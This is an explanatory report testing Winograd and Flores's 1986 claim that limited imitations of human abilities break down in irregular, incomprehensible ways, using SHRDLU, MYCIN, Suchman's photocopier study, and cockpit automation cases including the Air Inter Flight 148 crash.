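# Do limited imitations of human abilities break down in irregular and incomprehensible ways, and how can designers anticipate it?

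## The 1986 claim and how to test it

Many computer systems do part of what a person can do, such as answering questions in English, recommending a drug, or steering a car. In *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores made an early prediction about how such systems go wrong. Winograd was an American computer scientist who had written a celebrated language program around 1970, and Flores was a Chilean engineer and former government minister. They held that a system that only partly imitates human abilities will interrupt its users with "apparently irregular and incomprehensible breakdowns" (p. 137). They advised designers to anticipate breakdowns and to stop projecting human abilities onto machines.

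Winograd and Flores present their book as being about the design of computer technology, though much of it is philosophy. They challenge an assumption then common in research on artificial intelligence (AI) and on the mind, that thinking consists of manipulating symbols that stand for things in the world. O'Malley (1988), in *Book Reviews*, found the ideas stimulating but was disappointed by the book's own example of good design, an office program called The Coordinator. She also describes the practical disagreement behind the passage on page 137. Interface researchers assumed that a successful interface would need AI methods, especially the ability to understand ordinary language, while Winograd and Flores wanted tools that extend human abilities rather than mimic them.

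In this report, a *limited imitation* is a system that does part of what a human ability does, in a form that encourages people to expect the rest. A *failure* is a wrong output or action by the system, whether or not anyone notices it. A *breakdown* is the moment when a user has to stop because the system has not done what they took for granted. Failures are *irregular* when they occur where a user would not expect them, judging by the system's successes or by what people find hard. They are *incomprehensible* when the user cannot explain them as they happen, even if an engineer can explain them later.

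### The hammer

The idea of breakdown comes from the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, whose standard example is a hammer. A carpenter driving a nail does not think about the hammer. On Heidegger's account, the carpenter needs no explicit representation of it, because the ability to act comes from familiarity with hammering. Winograd and Flores use his term *readiness-to-hand* for this condition, in which people do not notice the tool they are using. A breakdown occurs when, for example, the head comes loose and the carpenter has to think about the hammer as an object with a shaft and a fault. Heidegger concluded from such cases that people form explicit representations of things only when their purposeful action breaks down.

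Conversation works in much the same way. Speakers attend to their subject and notice the structure of their talk only when something goes wrong. In O'Malley's summary of the book, language can work without any objective standard of meaning, as long as breakdowns are infrequent and both parties are ready to resolve them by talking.

When a hammer head comes loose, the carpenter sees the cause at once. Other breakdowns are more disorienting. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus described someone who reaches for a glass of water and gets milk by mistake. At first the drinker tastes neither water nor milk and wants to spit it out. The taste makes sense only once the drinker works out what the liquid is. The 1986 claim, on page 137, concerns breakdowns in which a machine's user is similarly confused but does not work out what has happened.

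### Why a partial imitation should surprise people

The argument starts from the observation that human skill rests on an unstated background. Winograd's *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (1973) gives the example of Sam and Bill, who want to take some girls to the movies, "but they didn't have any money". Grammar allows "they" to mean the girls. Readers know the social convention that the person who invites pays, so they take it to mean Sam and Bill.

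A program has only the background that somebody has spelled out and built into it. Dreyfus had also argued that a computer must process each piece of information explicitly or not at all, whereas a person's sense of the whole situation guides their attention without being turned into a list of facts.

The argument depends most on its next step, the claim that the spelling-out never ends. Another of Winograd's examples shows why one might think so. Somebody drops a bottle of Coke on a table "and it broke". If the speaker has just asked for the tool box, "it" is the table, since nothing in a tool box mends a bottle. If the speaker has asked for furniture polish, "it" is the bottle, since nobody polishes a table that has just broken. A programmer could write both rules down. But the speaker may have broken the table, repaired it and now want polish to cover the marks. Winograd adds that the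 speaker would then almost surely have mentioned the repair, which is a further rule, about what people bother to say. And none of these expectations can be relied on if the speaker begins by announcing a crazy dream.

So the program fails on inputs that require background it lacks, and users cannot see which inputs those are. The line between the inputs a system handles correctly and those it gets wrong is its *error boundary*. To find it by reflection, users would have to compare the program's background with their own. This is hard because, as the hammer example shows, people do not notice the background they act from. They fill in what is missing themselves and assume the program has it.

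This last step is also the weakest, because gaps in a program's background guarantee that it will fail but not that its failures will be hidden. A program could stop and report that it had reached its limit if its designers knew roughly where that limit was.

### Whether "never" is a matter of logic

Winograd and Flores state without qualification that our implicit beliefs and assumptions cannot all be made explicit. O'Malley could not tell whether they meant this as a strong, logical claim or a weaker, practical one. On the logical reading, people cannot step outside their own assumptions to list them, so no list could be complete. On the practical reading, a complete list is possible in principle but would take too long.

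In 1987, a year before her review, the two authors had replied to other reviewers in a way that leaned towards the logical reading. They described background as the practices and history in which a person lives, rather than a set of beliefs. If that is right, an inventory of beliefs would miss it, however long the inventory was. But this is a claim about what background is, and a reader who thinks of background as a very large stock of facts has no reason to accept it.

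John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, was such a reader. In *Winograd's vagueness*, a short note on the book, McCarthy (1986) admitted that some of its examples were difficult for the formal methods that AI had used so far. He especially liked the question of whether there is water in the refrigerator, where the right answer depends on whether the asker is thirsty or worried about damp. He thought that handling such examples properly would require extending non-monotonic reasoning considerably, a kind of logic in which a new fact can cancel an earlier conclusion, and perhaps developing a formal theory of contexts as well. He saw nothing in the book to show that this research programme must fail.

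The practical reading goes back at least to the seventeenth-century philosopher René Descartes, whom Dreyfus quotes. Descartes held that machines might do many things as well as people, or better, but would still be certain to fail at others. He argued that reason can be used in any situation, whereas a machine needs a special arrangement of parts for each action, and in practice no machine could contain enough of them. Dreyfus was not convinced, because a modern computer can be in astronomically many states. He argued instead that coping with new situations may require a body and a practical life.

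Dreyfus also predicted which abilities machines would not acquire. He thought further progress towards a machine that takes dictation was unlikely, but phones now take dictation routinely. Such forecasts have held up poorly. The 1986 claim is less vulnerable to technical progress because it concerns how a partial imitation fails and sets no limit on how much of human ability machines can imitate.

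The practical reading is enough for that claim. Every system reaches its users with a finite background, and they run into whatever gaps it has at that point. The logical reading would add that no later version could close all of those gaps.

### A toy world and a medical adviser

Two research programs show what sort of evidence was available in 1986. One was Winograd's own. SHRDLU conversed in typed English, but only about a simulated scene containing a toy robot arm, some blocks and pyramids, a table and a box. Winograd thought it impossible to isolate a person's knowledge of language from the rest of what the person knows, and foolish to try to give a program all of it, so he chose a world small enough to cover in depth. Within that world the program was impressive. Told to pick up a big red block, it first found a place for the green one that was in the way. It could report what it had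 done, in what order and why.

SHRDLU's limits were easy to see. When told to grasp "the pyramid" in a scene with three, it replied that it did not understand which one the user meant. Asked an ambiguous question about things "on top of" green cubes, it offered two readings to choose from. It interrupted at the word "steeple" to report that the word was unknown, then accepted a definition (a stack of two green cubes and a pyramid) and built one. When asked whether a pyramid can support a pyramid, it replied that it did not know, because the scene contained no example and the program could not examine its own procedures. It tried to stack two pyramids when told to, but failed.

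In the published dialogue, this limited imitation breaks down in ways that are neither irregular nor hard to understand. Programmers choose their own sample dialogues, so this is weak evidence of what other users would have experienced, but it does show that a narrow program can fail in ways users can see. But Winograd also warned that the surface of a program's output can deceive. He pointed to ELIZA and STUDENT, two 1960s programs that performed impressively because what they had to understand was severely restricted.

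The other program, MYCIN, advised physicians on antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It was a *rule-based program*, in which people wrote the program's knowledge as rules that each paired a pattern with an action. Whenever a pattern matched the facts MYCIN held, the program carried out the corresponding action. It collected those facts by asking the physician questions, and the physician typed only single words or standard phrases, so MYCIN never had to process unrestricted English.

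MYCIN was very good within its field. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, gave ten difficult meningitis cases to the program, five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student. They also included the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated the hundred prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. They judged MYCIN's advice acceptable in 52 of 80 ratings, or 65 per cent. The faculty specialists scored between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent, the physicians who had treated the patients 57.5, and the student 30. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable pathogen, while two of the faculty specialists each missed one.

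There were only ten cases, and MYCIN and the best specialist differed by two ratings out of eighty, so the result supports the claim that MYCIN was level with specialists, but nothing stronger. In three cases, MYCIN did not get majority approval from the eight raters. Each time it had prescribed penicillin where many of them wanted a second drug or a different combination, and in one case four raters had prescribed the same treatment as MYCIN. A specialist would recognise these as ordinary disagreements between colleagues.

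McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, describes a different kind of failure. Given a patient with the cholera bacterium in his intestines, MYCIN recommends two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera well before then. McCarthy's explanation starts with what MYCIN can represent, which includes bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not illness, death, doctors or hospitals. He calls programs of this kind "brittle", meaning that they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually do not recognise their own limitations.

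MYCIN did detect some gaps in its knowledge. Given a bacterium that it had no entry for, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, it returned "unrecognized response". A physician who had seen that message could reasonably conclude that the program stops when a case falls outside its knowledge, and would then be even less prepared for its confident advice on cholera. This inconsistency is the closest that the early evidence comes to the irregularity that Winograd and Flores predicted.

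McCarthy's MYCIN example is evidence about failures, but hardly about breakdowns. He was probing the program with an infection outside its two fields, and nobody had put MYCIN into production use. He presumed that a real physician would know the diarrhoea needed treatment and look elsewhere for how to treat it. In his view, MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense, provided its user had some and understood the program's limitations. McCarthy had made the general point in *What is common sense and what programs need it* (1983), where he wrote that until programs have common sense, a human has to use his own to decide whether a program is usable in a given situation.

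The experts McCarthy consulted disagreed about whether doctors could carry that burden. Some would have been content to sell MYCIN if someone kept its database up to date. Others thought it was nowhere near usable outside experiments, because it could not detect its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that the pessimists had partly adopted programmers' habit of assuming that users are idiots. Settling the question would have required watching doctors use the program on a ward, which nobody in this exchange had done.

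### Three questions for the cases

The word "apparently" limits Winograd and Flores's claim to how failures appear to users, so the failures can still have causes. An engineer can trace the cholera advice to MYCIN's rules and a missing concept, and anyone who understands the trace can predict the same advice next time. A later explanation from the makers therefore does not refute the claim. A list of errors is not enough to confirm it, because the evidence must also cover what people working with the system expected of it and whether they could say why it failed.

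Systems have also changed since 1986 in ways that affect the argument. A *neural network* is a program whose rules nobody writes; a training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, example by example, until the outputs are mostly right. A *language model* is a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and follow instructions. An *agent* is a language model that acts through tools over many steps with little human input. Systems like these absorb much background that no one has spelled out, so the original reason for expecting gaps does not apply to them. The prediction could still hold, because gaps may remain for other reasons. They may also be harder to find, since a neural network has no list of concepts like the one McCarthy read through for MYCIN.

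Three questions separate the parts of the claim:

1. Are the failures irregular? People who have watched a system succeed form an idea of where it will fail, and the test is whether the failures fall there. SHRDLU's unknown words do. MYCIN's advice on cholera does not, at least for someone who judges the program as one would judge a doctor.

2. Are they incomprehensible, and to whom? The claim concerns the user at the moment of breakdown. An engineer with the program's records may understand the failure perfectly well, and so may the same user after a month of practice. A case in which users soon learn the pattern would limit the claim to beginners.

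3. Does imitation cause them? The explanation that Winograd and Flores's argument suggests is that human-like success invites people to expect the rest of the human ability: a doctor who knows the drug for cholera also knows that cholera kills. But a complicated machine that tells its operators too little may baffle them without resembling a person at all. The two authors themselves concede, later in the book, that every design process selects a finite set of anticipations and so cannot avoid breakdowns completely, which is as true of a hammer as of a chatbot. If a system that imitates nobody surprises its users in the same way, then complexity or poor feedback is enough. If the users of a limited imitation can see its failures coming, then the trouble lies in how designers build particular imitations, and they can do something about it short of giving up imitation altogether.

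## The photocopier that tried to coach its users

Nobody had watched doctors use MYCIN on a ward, but the anthropologist Lucy Suchman filmed people using another expert system, which guided newcomers through jobs on a large office photocopier. She made the recordings at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California during her doctoral research. Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, reported the results a year before Winograd and Flores published their claim about limited imitations. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, calls the book that followed in 1987 a landmark among principled challenges to the assumptions of AI.

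The copier's designers wanted its help system to work like a human coach in person, fitting each instruction to what the user had just done. Suchman cites a 1982 study by Julie Burke in which people explained how to assemble a toy water pump. Face to face, instructors said little at first, watched the learner and added more where needed. When they could only record their instructions, they tended to over-explain, apparently to head off every possible difficulty.

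### How the coaching worked

The user first answered questions on a screen, such as whether the original was bound, how many copies to make and whether to print on both sides. The program treated the answers as the user's intention, selected a plan for that job and displayed the steps one screen at a time. Each screen ended with an instruction to do something the copier could detect, such as closing a cover or selecting "Start", and doing so brought up the next screen.

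The program chose the next screen by working backwards from the final step, printing. It checked whether the copier met the requirements for printing, such as having the control panel set, the automatic feeder raised and the document cover closed. At the first unmet requirement, it displayed the instruction for meeting it.

This method could make the machine seem very considerate. Two users copying a book found that its pages were larger than standard paper, so they restarted the job with a reduction in size. One predicted that the screen would soon offer "Start", as it had before, and it did. The program had skipped three instructions that the users had already carried out. But it had registered only that the cover was closed, and had no record of what the users had done and no way of detecting whether there was a book on the glass.

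### Filming the users

Suchman recruited people who had never used the system, because its designers intended it to need no introduction. She encouraged them to work in pairs. Two people sharing a simple job have to tell each other what they think is going on, so she could follow their reasoning without asking about it. She chose tasks she had seen newcomers struggle with in real offices, such as making five two-sided copies of a bound document, then left the users alone with the machine and a video camera.

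She arranged the transcripts in four columns. The first held what the users said and did that the copier could not detect, and the second held the few actions that it could. The third held the copier's response, and the fourth held the designer's reason for it. Readers can compare what the users thought was happening with what the design assumed by reading across a row. In a 1986 conference talk about the study, published as *Talk with Machines, Redux* (Suchman, 2021), she described the copier's access to its users as a view through a pin-hole.

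### An instruction that came back

The automatic feeder could not take a book, so to make two-sided copies of one, users first had to copy its pages onto loose sheets for the feeder. They had to raise the hinged feeder unit, lay the book on the glass underneath and slide a "document cover" across it. Several pairs of users mistook the whole feeder unit for the document cover and shut it. The program then detected that the feeder was down when the job required it to be up, so it went back to the earlier screen with the instruction to raise it.

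One pair did not notice that they had seen this screen before. They thought it was the next step, so they assumed they had done the last one correctly. One of them said they must have closed the cover, although the other pointed out that she had not slid anything and had "just banged it down".

Another pair read the instruction again, found that they had already done what it asked and concluded that the copier must be about to start by itself. They waited, but nothing happened. One of them then asked why the machine was telling them to release the feeder again. A note on the screen explained that raising the feeder made it possible to place a bound document on the glass. She took the repeated instruction as a criticism of how they had placed their book, and inferred that it was not lying "like it's supposed to be".

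The pair had made a different mistake. The copier could not detect how a book was lying, and it repeated the instruction only because the feeder was down and needed raising again. Her explanation was reasonable, and it would probably have been right if a person watching them had repeated the instruction.

Both pairs found the sliding cover after going through the steps again and looking more carefully at the machine. So the breakdown was incomprehensible to the users when it happened, but they could explain it later in the same session.

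### An error that looked like success

In another recording, two users wanted four copies of a three-page document. The screen displayed an instruction to place all their originals in the feeder, but there is no sign that they read it. Older copiers took one page at a time, and one of the users put in only the first page. Here is the episode condensed into Suchman's four columns.

| What the copier could not detect | What it detected | What it did | What the design assumed |
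|---|---|---|---|
| The user means to copy three pages, one after another | Paper in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to press "Start" | The whole document is loaded |
| She is copying page one | "Start" selected | Made four copies, then displayed the instruction to remove the originals | The job is done |
| She is making room for page two | Feeder empty | Displayed the instruction to remove the copies | The user is clearing up |
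| She has loaded page two and expects to continue | Paper in the feeder | Displayed the instruction to remove the originals again | The originals are still in the feeder |

After the first four copies came out, the user asked aloud, "So it made four of the first?" and looked at the screen, which displayed a message that the copies had been made. She took this as a yes. A coach standing beside her would have known from that question alone that she had misunderstood the procedure. When the instruction to remove the originals reappeared, she interpreted it to fit her own plan, saying that she had moved the original and put in the second page. She then waited for the copier to print, but it would not continue until she emptied the feeder.

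The screens did list some of the program's assumptions. The one with the "Start" button included the statement that the document to be copied was in the feeder. But a user copying page one could take "the document" to mean page one, so the statement gave her no reason to stop.

In a third case, a pair of users had done nothing wrong. They had asked for five copies of a book, and the copier was first making a loose set of pages from which it would later make the five copies. The opening screen had explained this procedure, but when the pair got one copy of the first page, they thought that something had failed. The next instruction was correct, but it did not address what to do about the four copies they thought were missing.

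### Failures after success

The pair who had correctly predicted the "Start" button later provided the clearest evidence of irregularity. They had made their loose set and used it to produce two-sided copies, but the pages came out in the wrong order, so they began again. As before, they expected the program to skip the work they had already done. One of them thought it would continue once it "realizes that we've done all that". This time the program displayed the instruction to raise the feeder for a bound document and did not move on.

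To the users, the two attempts were alike because each was a second try at the same job. In the first, the copier could detect the closed cover, which happened to reflect the work they had done. But it had no way to detect the loose set in the second, and their answers on the first screen still described the original as bound. Because the first attempt had worked, the users had good reason to expect the second to work too.

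They first tried to trick the program by opening and shutting part of the machine, hoping "it'll think we're done". Suchman notes that this would have worked if they had moved the right cover as well. They then found a way out by going back to the opening questions and answering "No" when asked whether the document was bound. By then they were treating the program as something that acted on its settings, and they had worked out which setting to change.

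### Reading a machine as a partner

Suchman attributes the users' mistakes to habits from conversation, where people expect each remark to respond to the one before. The users expected the same of the copier, so they took a new instruction to mean that they had carried out the last one properly, and no response to mean that they had not finished. If an instruction came back, they thought they were supposed either to repeat the action, as when copying page after page, or to correct something they had done.

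These expectations were often useful. One pair, told to remove the copies from the output tray, took the originals out of the feeder instead. After fifteen seconds of silence, they looked at the instruction again and found the right tray. Sometimes chance made the copier seem more responsive than it was. One user had just begun to ask where a part was when the screen changed to a picture of it. The change came when the copier finished setting its control panel and had nothing to do with her question.

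But the same expectations misled users when the sensors could not distinguish a wrong action from the right one, because the next instruction then appeared on time and looked like approval. The expectations also failed when an action undid an earlier step and sent the program back. Suchman argues that such a loop does not occur in conversation, so newcomers had no ready interpretation for it. The nearest case she can find is a bad telephone line on which two people keep saying "hello", neither knowing whether the other is answering or calling.

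This is the most direct early evidence that imitation can make a failure incomprehensible. The copier displayed the wrong instruction because it could detect little of what was happening. But the user concluded that her book was crooked because she took the instruction as a reply from something that had seen what she did.

People in conversation also repair misunderstandings by asking "Who?", repeating a puzzling word or rephrasing a request that was not understood. The copier's users constantly did this with each other, but none of it reached the program. In her 1986 talk, Suchman quoted Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. One of ELIZA's main aims had been to conceal its lack of understanding, but he thought an effective conversational system would have to reveal its misunderstandings.

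### How much the study can show

Suchman studied one machine and does not give the number of users. She selected the episodes to show how misunderstandings arise, so they cannot show how common misunderstandings were. She describes herself as committed to one account of human action and opposed to the account the designers had relied on. In her acknowledgements, she thanks Winograd for conversations and Dreyfus for serving on her thesis committee, so her work is not fully independent of the ideas behind the 1986 claim. The transcripts partly reduce this problem, because readers can check her interpretations against what the users said.

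More seriously, she had no comparison group using the same copier without the coaching. The closest comparison is her own earlier study, done after users had complained that the copier was "too complicated". She spent about twenty hours in offices watching newcomers operate it with written instructions and no help system. They were visibly confused, and so was she, so the coaching cannot have been the only source of confusion. Part names such as "document cover" were easy to mistake, and copying a book took two stages where most people would expect one.

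The coaching seems to have added a kind of confusion that a printed card could not, because the copier could appear to approve of a mistake or send a user back to an earlier step. A fair test would show some users the same screens but let them turn the pages themselves, so that a new instruction could not look like a response to what they had done. If those users recovered from mistakes sooner, that would support Suchman's explanation, but if they did just as badly, the copier's complexity would be the more likely cause.

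### The defence of planning

Suchman also drew a broader conclusion from the study about human action in general. She contrasts a European navigator, who charts a course and relates every move to it, with a navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, who sets out for a destination and steers by the wind, waves and stars as conditions change. She argued that all action is essentially like the Truk navigator's, even when people have made plans. On her view, plans are necessarily vague, and people use them to guide or explain what they do. The copier's designers had instead assumed that plans produce actions, and so that the way to interpret an action is to find the plan behind it.

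The main published reply, Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* (1993), defended the symbol-manipulation view of thinking against critics including Suchman, Winograd and Flores. Vera and Simon argued that these critics had attacked a caricature, because a symbolic program need not follow a fixed plan. It can act directly on what it perceives, or alternate between perceiving, reasoning and acting. Some existing programs continually revised their description of the problem they were solving.

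Vera and Simon quote the 1986 warning about limited imitations. They heartily endorse studying how people use computers and what problems they meet, but see no conflict between that and symbolic models of thought. They also doubt that design can spare users much learning, since users have to know a good deal about what a system does. They point out that puzzling interruptions are common away from computers too. A driver going to buy milk may see smoke coming from the tyres and realise that he won't get the milk, although the smoke has nothing to do with shopping.

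Applied to the copier, their argument suggests that the machine failed because its plan was rigid and it had too few sensors, and that better engineering could improve both. The transcripts do not rule this out. Suchman grants that a check for more than one page is easy to imagine for the three-page document, but adds that other versions of the same problem would be harder to test for. This dispute is close to McCarthy's disagreement with Winograd and Flores over whether missing background is a practical or a permanent difficulty.

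Suchman (1993) replied to Vera and Simon in the same issue of *Cognitive Science*, in *Response to Vera and Simon's situated action*. Her 1985 position was already more moderate than the most extreme view they set out to refute, which was that internal models of the world have no effect on behaviour. She had said that plans are one of the resources people use, but that they do not determine what people do. William Clancey (1993) also replied, in *Situated action*, arguing that the stored symbols in a program are descriptions written by a human interpreter and need not resemble representations in the brain. According to a later philosophical commentary, *Situated cognition*, Vera and Simon rebutted many of their opponents' claims but overlooked an important reading of the arguments.

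The dispute matters more for theories of the mind than for the 1986 claim. A program that revised its plans could still mislead people if it responded like a coach but missed most of what they did.

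## Cockpit automation, which surprises pilots without imitating them

Suchman's study left open how much of the users' confusion came from imitation and how much from the machine's complexity. Airliner autopilots allow a rough comparison because they take over part of a pilot's work without conversing or otherwise behaving like a person. They also follow rules that their designers know completely.

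### Flight modes

An autopilot needs a target and a rule for reaching it, and pilots call the rule a *mode*. One mode holds a heading, another holds an altitude, and another descends at a set number of feet per minute. On the Boeing 737-300, an airliner from the 1980s, pilots could dial single targets into a panel. They could also type a whole route, with speeds and altitudes, into a computer called the *flight management system*, which then worked through the targets in order. Small labels on a screen showed which modes were active.

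An autopilot can change modes without a command from the pilot. When a climbing aircraft reaches its target altitude, the autopilot switches to holding that altitude. If a pilot sets a descent rate that takes the speed outside its permitted range, the autopilot stops following that rate and switches to another mode. A pilot who misses such a change may act as if the old mode were still active. Researchers call this *mode confusion*, and they use *automation surprise* for cases where the aircraft does something the crew did not expect.

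### Air Inter Flight 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 flying from Lyon to Strasbourg hit a mountain during its approach, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. A French commission used the plane's recorders to reconstruct the flight in the *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (Ministry of Transport and Tourism, 1993).

The A320's autopilot let the pilot control this kind of descent by setting either a slope in degrees, in *flight path angle* mode, or a rate in feet per minute, in *vertical speed* mode. Both modes used the same knob and the same small window. A slope of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a rate of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "33", because the window displayed rates in hundreds of feet per minute.

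A single button switched between the modes and also changed how the autopilot steered. It paired vertical speed with steering by heading, and flight path angle with steering along a track over the ground. The airline's procedure was to select the angle mode before the final turn. But the controller was giving the crew headings to fly, and the commission thought the captain might have delayed switching to make the headings easier to follow.

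The captain had told his co-pilot that they would descend at 3.3 degrees. He started down from 5,000 feet, and the autopilot settled into a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

At the aircraft's speed of 180 to 190 knots, the two settings produce very different descents. An aircraft's rate of descent is its speed multiplied by the sine of its descent angle. At 180 knots, it covers about 18,230 feet per minute along its path, so an angle of 3.3 degrees, whose sine is 0.0576, gives a descent rate of about 1,050 feet per minute. The other mode's descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute requires a much steeper angle, whose sine is 3,300 divided by 18,230.

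| | Flight path angle mode | Vertical speed mode |
|---|---|---|
| Digits in the window | 3.3 | 33 |
| Descent rate at 180 knots | 1,050 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Descent rate at 190 knots | 1,110 feet per minute | 3,300 feet per minute |
| Descent angle at 180 knots | 3.3 degrees | 10.4 degrees |
| Descent angle at 190 knots | 3.3 degrees | 9.9 degrees |

The aircraft therefore descended about three times as fast as it would have at the planned angle. The commission gives about 800 feet per minute as the normal rate for this approach, which corresponds to a speed nearer 137 knots. The actual descent rate was four times the normal one.

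The aircraft struck the mountain at about 2,620 feet, 58 seconds after starting its descent. At a 3.3-degree angle, it would have lost only about 1,000 feet in that time and been nearly 1,400 feet higher.

Both pilots spent most of that minute trying to line up with the runway after turning too tightly. Twenty-eight seconds before impact, the captain noticed that the speed was rising and extended the airbrakes, but did not ask why. About twelve seconds later, he said they would have to watch that "it doesn't descend". The co-pilot then reported on their alignment, and neither pilot changed the descent.

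### What the inquiry could establish

The commission could not identify a scenario "with any certainty", but it rated two explanations "quite probable". In one, the captain believed the autopilot was in angle mode because he had either forgotten to change modes or pressed an identical button nearby that switched the altitude units. In the other, he knew he was in vertical speed mode but dialled "33" from memory of the briefing, without thinking about the units.

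The commission rated a fault in the control panel "not very probable". Eight months after the accident, a faulty memory chip in another A320 changed the descent rates the pilots had set. The commission estimated that this fault occurred about once per million flying hours. Reported incidents suggested that crews failed to notice a mode error for some time about ten times as often.

The commission also found that the layout made errors easier to make. The mode button was some way from the knob, so a pilot could be interrupted between two steps that belonged together. The digits were three times the size of the letters that identified the mode. But the commission could not show that the layout had caused this crew's error. According to the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-111 F-GGED, Monday 20 January 1992*, it formally concluded that the design could have contributed to the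 accident.

If either of the favoured explanations is right, the autopilot did what the captain had set it to do. Nobody realised before the impact that the aircraft was doing something they had not intended, so the crew did not experience a breakdown. Flight 148 therefore shows how a mode error can go unnoticed, but evidence about surprise has to come from pilots who noticed something wrong and tried to explain it.

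### Surprises in everyday flying

Nadine Sarter and David Woods of Ohio State University collected such evidence in three studies that followed up a survey by Earl Wiener, and reported them in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993). In Wiener's survey, about 55 per cent of Boeing 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft said that its automation still surprised them.

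A questionnaire went to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. They had flown the aircraft for 944 hours on average. About two thirds agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 per cent agreed that they did not understand some modes or features of the flight management system.

The pilots also reported particular incidents, most often (54 reports) that the computer rejected what they typed, largely because the airline was using three slightly different versions of the software. Another 38 reports concerned the logic of the mode that calculates and flies a descent. In 25 of these, pilots could not picture the path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate or understand what the aircraft did. Another 28 reports concerned mode changes the pilots had not commanded.

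In one incident, air traffic control told a crew to level off 2,000 feet below their planned cruising altitude, and they did not enter the new altitude in the computer. When the aircraft reached the point where it should have started down, it stayed level, although the crew had switched on everything they thought necessary. Its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots before they found the cause. When they did start the descent, the computer used a rate of 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its path. The crew found the failure incomprehensible at first, but then worked out an exact explanation.

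Other surprises arose because the computer kept speeds on separate pages. A crew might enter a lower speed on the cruise page, and the aircraft would then speed up when the descent began because the descent page still had the old speed. Pilots wanted an entry on one page to carry over to related pages. One could argue that they were expecting common sense from the machine, since a human co-pilot would probably have asked about the old speed, but their suggestion was simpler than that, and people might also expect it of a form or a spreadsheet.

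The survey cannot show how common surprises are, because it asked for examples and the 15 per cent of pilots who replied may have had more to report than the rest. The observations that Sarter and Woods made during training are a useful check.

Sarter watched ten crews learning to fly the 737-300 in fifteen three-hour simulator sessions. The crews soon mastered standard tasks, but in later sessions their errors and questions revealed gaps in their *mental models*, their ideas of what the system could do and when it would fail. Some pilots could describe what the automatic throttles did during a normal take-off but had difficulty applying that knowledge to an abandoned one. Some did not know how to leave the mode used for landing, or did not realise that the autopilot had switched to holding altitude and needed a new command to climb.

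In the third study, twenty experienced pilots flew a simulated trip of about an hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Sarter and Woods built the flight around problems they had already found. For example, the controller sent pilots off their route, and they then had to get the autopilot to rejoin it, which was possible only under certain conditions. The pilots handled standard situations, but the experiment revealed gaps that could affect them in unusual situations when they had little time.

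Wiener had summed up the questions pilots most often asked in these cockpits as "What is it doing?", "Why did it do that?" and "What will it do next?" Sarter and Woods found that the difficulties they had collected fit these questions. Pilots lost track of the current target, could not explain a mode change, or could not predict the next one.

These breakdowns are incomprehensible, and the automation does not obviously imitate a person. They are also partly irregular, since a pilot who could use a mode successfully in ordinary flight could not easily tell when that knowledge would be insufficient. Experience reduced the confusion. Among pilots new to computerised cockpits, 54 per cent said there were modes or features they did not understand, compared with 11 per cent of those who had flown such an aircraft before. But the more experienced group had only 19 pilots, and 42 per cent of them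 still reported surprises.

### Bainbridge on the work left to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had offered an explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial control rooms. Designers often automate a task because they think people are unreliable. But they leave people the tasks they cannot work out how to automate, including handling situations nobody foresaw, so people have to take over when the work is hardest.

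Automation also takes away the practice that prepares people for those moments. Manual skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need. Bainbridge warned that the first generation of operators could rely on skills learned before automation, but later generations would never have had the chance to learn them.

She thought monitoring was no easier. People's attention slips when they watch a display on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour, and inattention was also a problem with the safety operator in Tempe. An operator also cannot check every decision of a computer that was installed because it decides faster and weighs more information than a person can. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators would have the least practice at stepping in.

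Some of this fits Flight 148 well. The captain had flown 162 hours on the A320 and the co-pilot 61. They had little chance to practise with the angle mode, which pilots used mainly for a type of approach that Air Inter rarely flew. The commission estimated that pilots need about 500 hours to make complex procedures automatic, and cited research estimating that they need about 800 hours to understand the limits of their own knowledge of such an aircraft.

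Other parts fit less well. The captain had 8,806 flying hours, almost all on other aircraft, and nothing suggests that he had forgotten how to fly by hand. He never tried to take over because he did not know he needed to. The crew were in one of the busiest parts of the flight, so boredom had not dulled their attention. They lacked practice in managing the automation itself. Accident records also show a peak when pilots have around 250 hours on a new type of aircraft, and the commission thought pilots were more vulnerable during this period whatever they were flying.

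The commission listed Bainbridge and Woods among the researchers whose work it found particularly useful, so its agreement with them is not independent support for their ideas. The facts in its analysis can still help test those ideas.

### Norman on missing feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist, argued in *The 'problem' with automation* (1990) that automation caused trouble because it gave the people responsible for it too little information about what it was doing, not because it did too much of their work.

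Norman imagines a captain who hands control to an autopilot on one flight and to a co-pilot on another. From the captain's point of view, both flights are automated, but a co-pilot who had to steer harder and harder to keep the aircraft straight would mention it. In 1985, an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 lost power, and the autopilot corrected for the uneven thrust until it had nearly reached its limit. The aircraft then rolled and fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In Norman's view, the autopilot's smooth corrections had hidden the growing problem.

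He thought that automation had reached an awkward middle level, where it could take control but could not deal with every abnormal situation or keep people properly informed. More capable automation might therefore be safer if it gave a running commentary, as colleagues do. This is nearly the opposite of what Winograd and Flores advised, since it would give the autopilot a habit of human colleagues. Suchman's copier shows the risk of a machine that seems to comment on its users' work.

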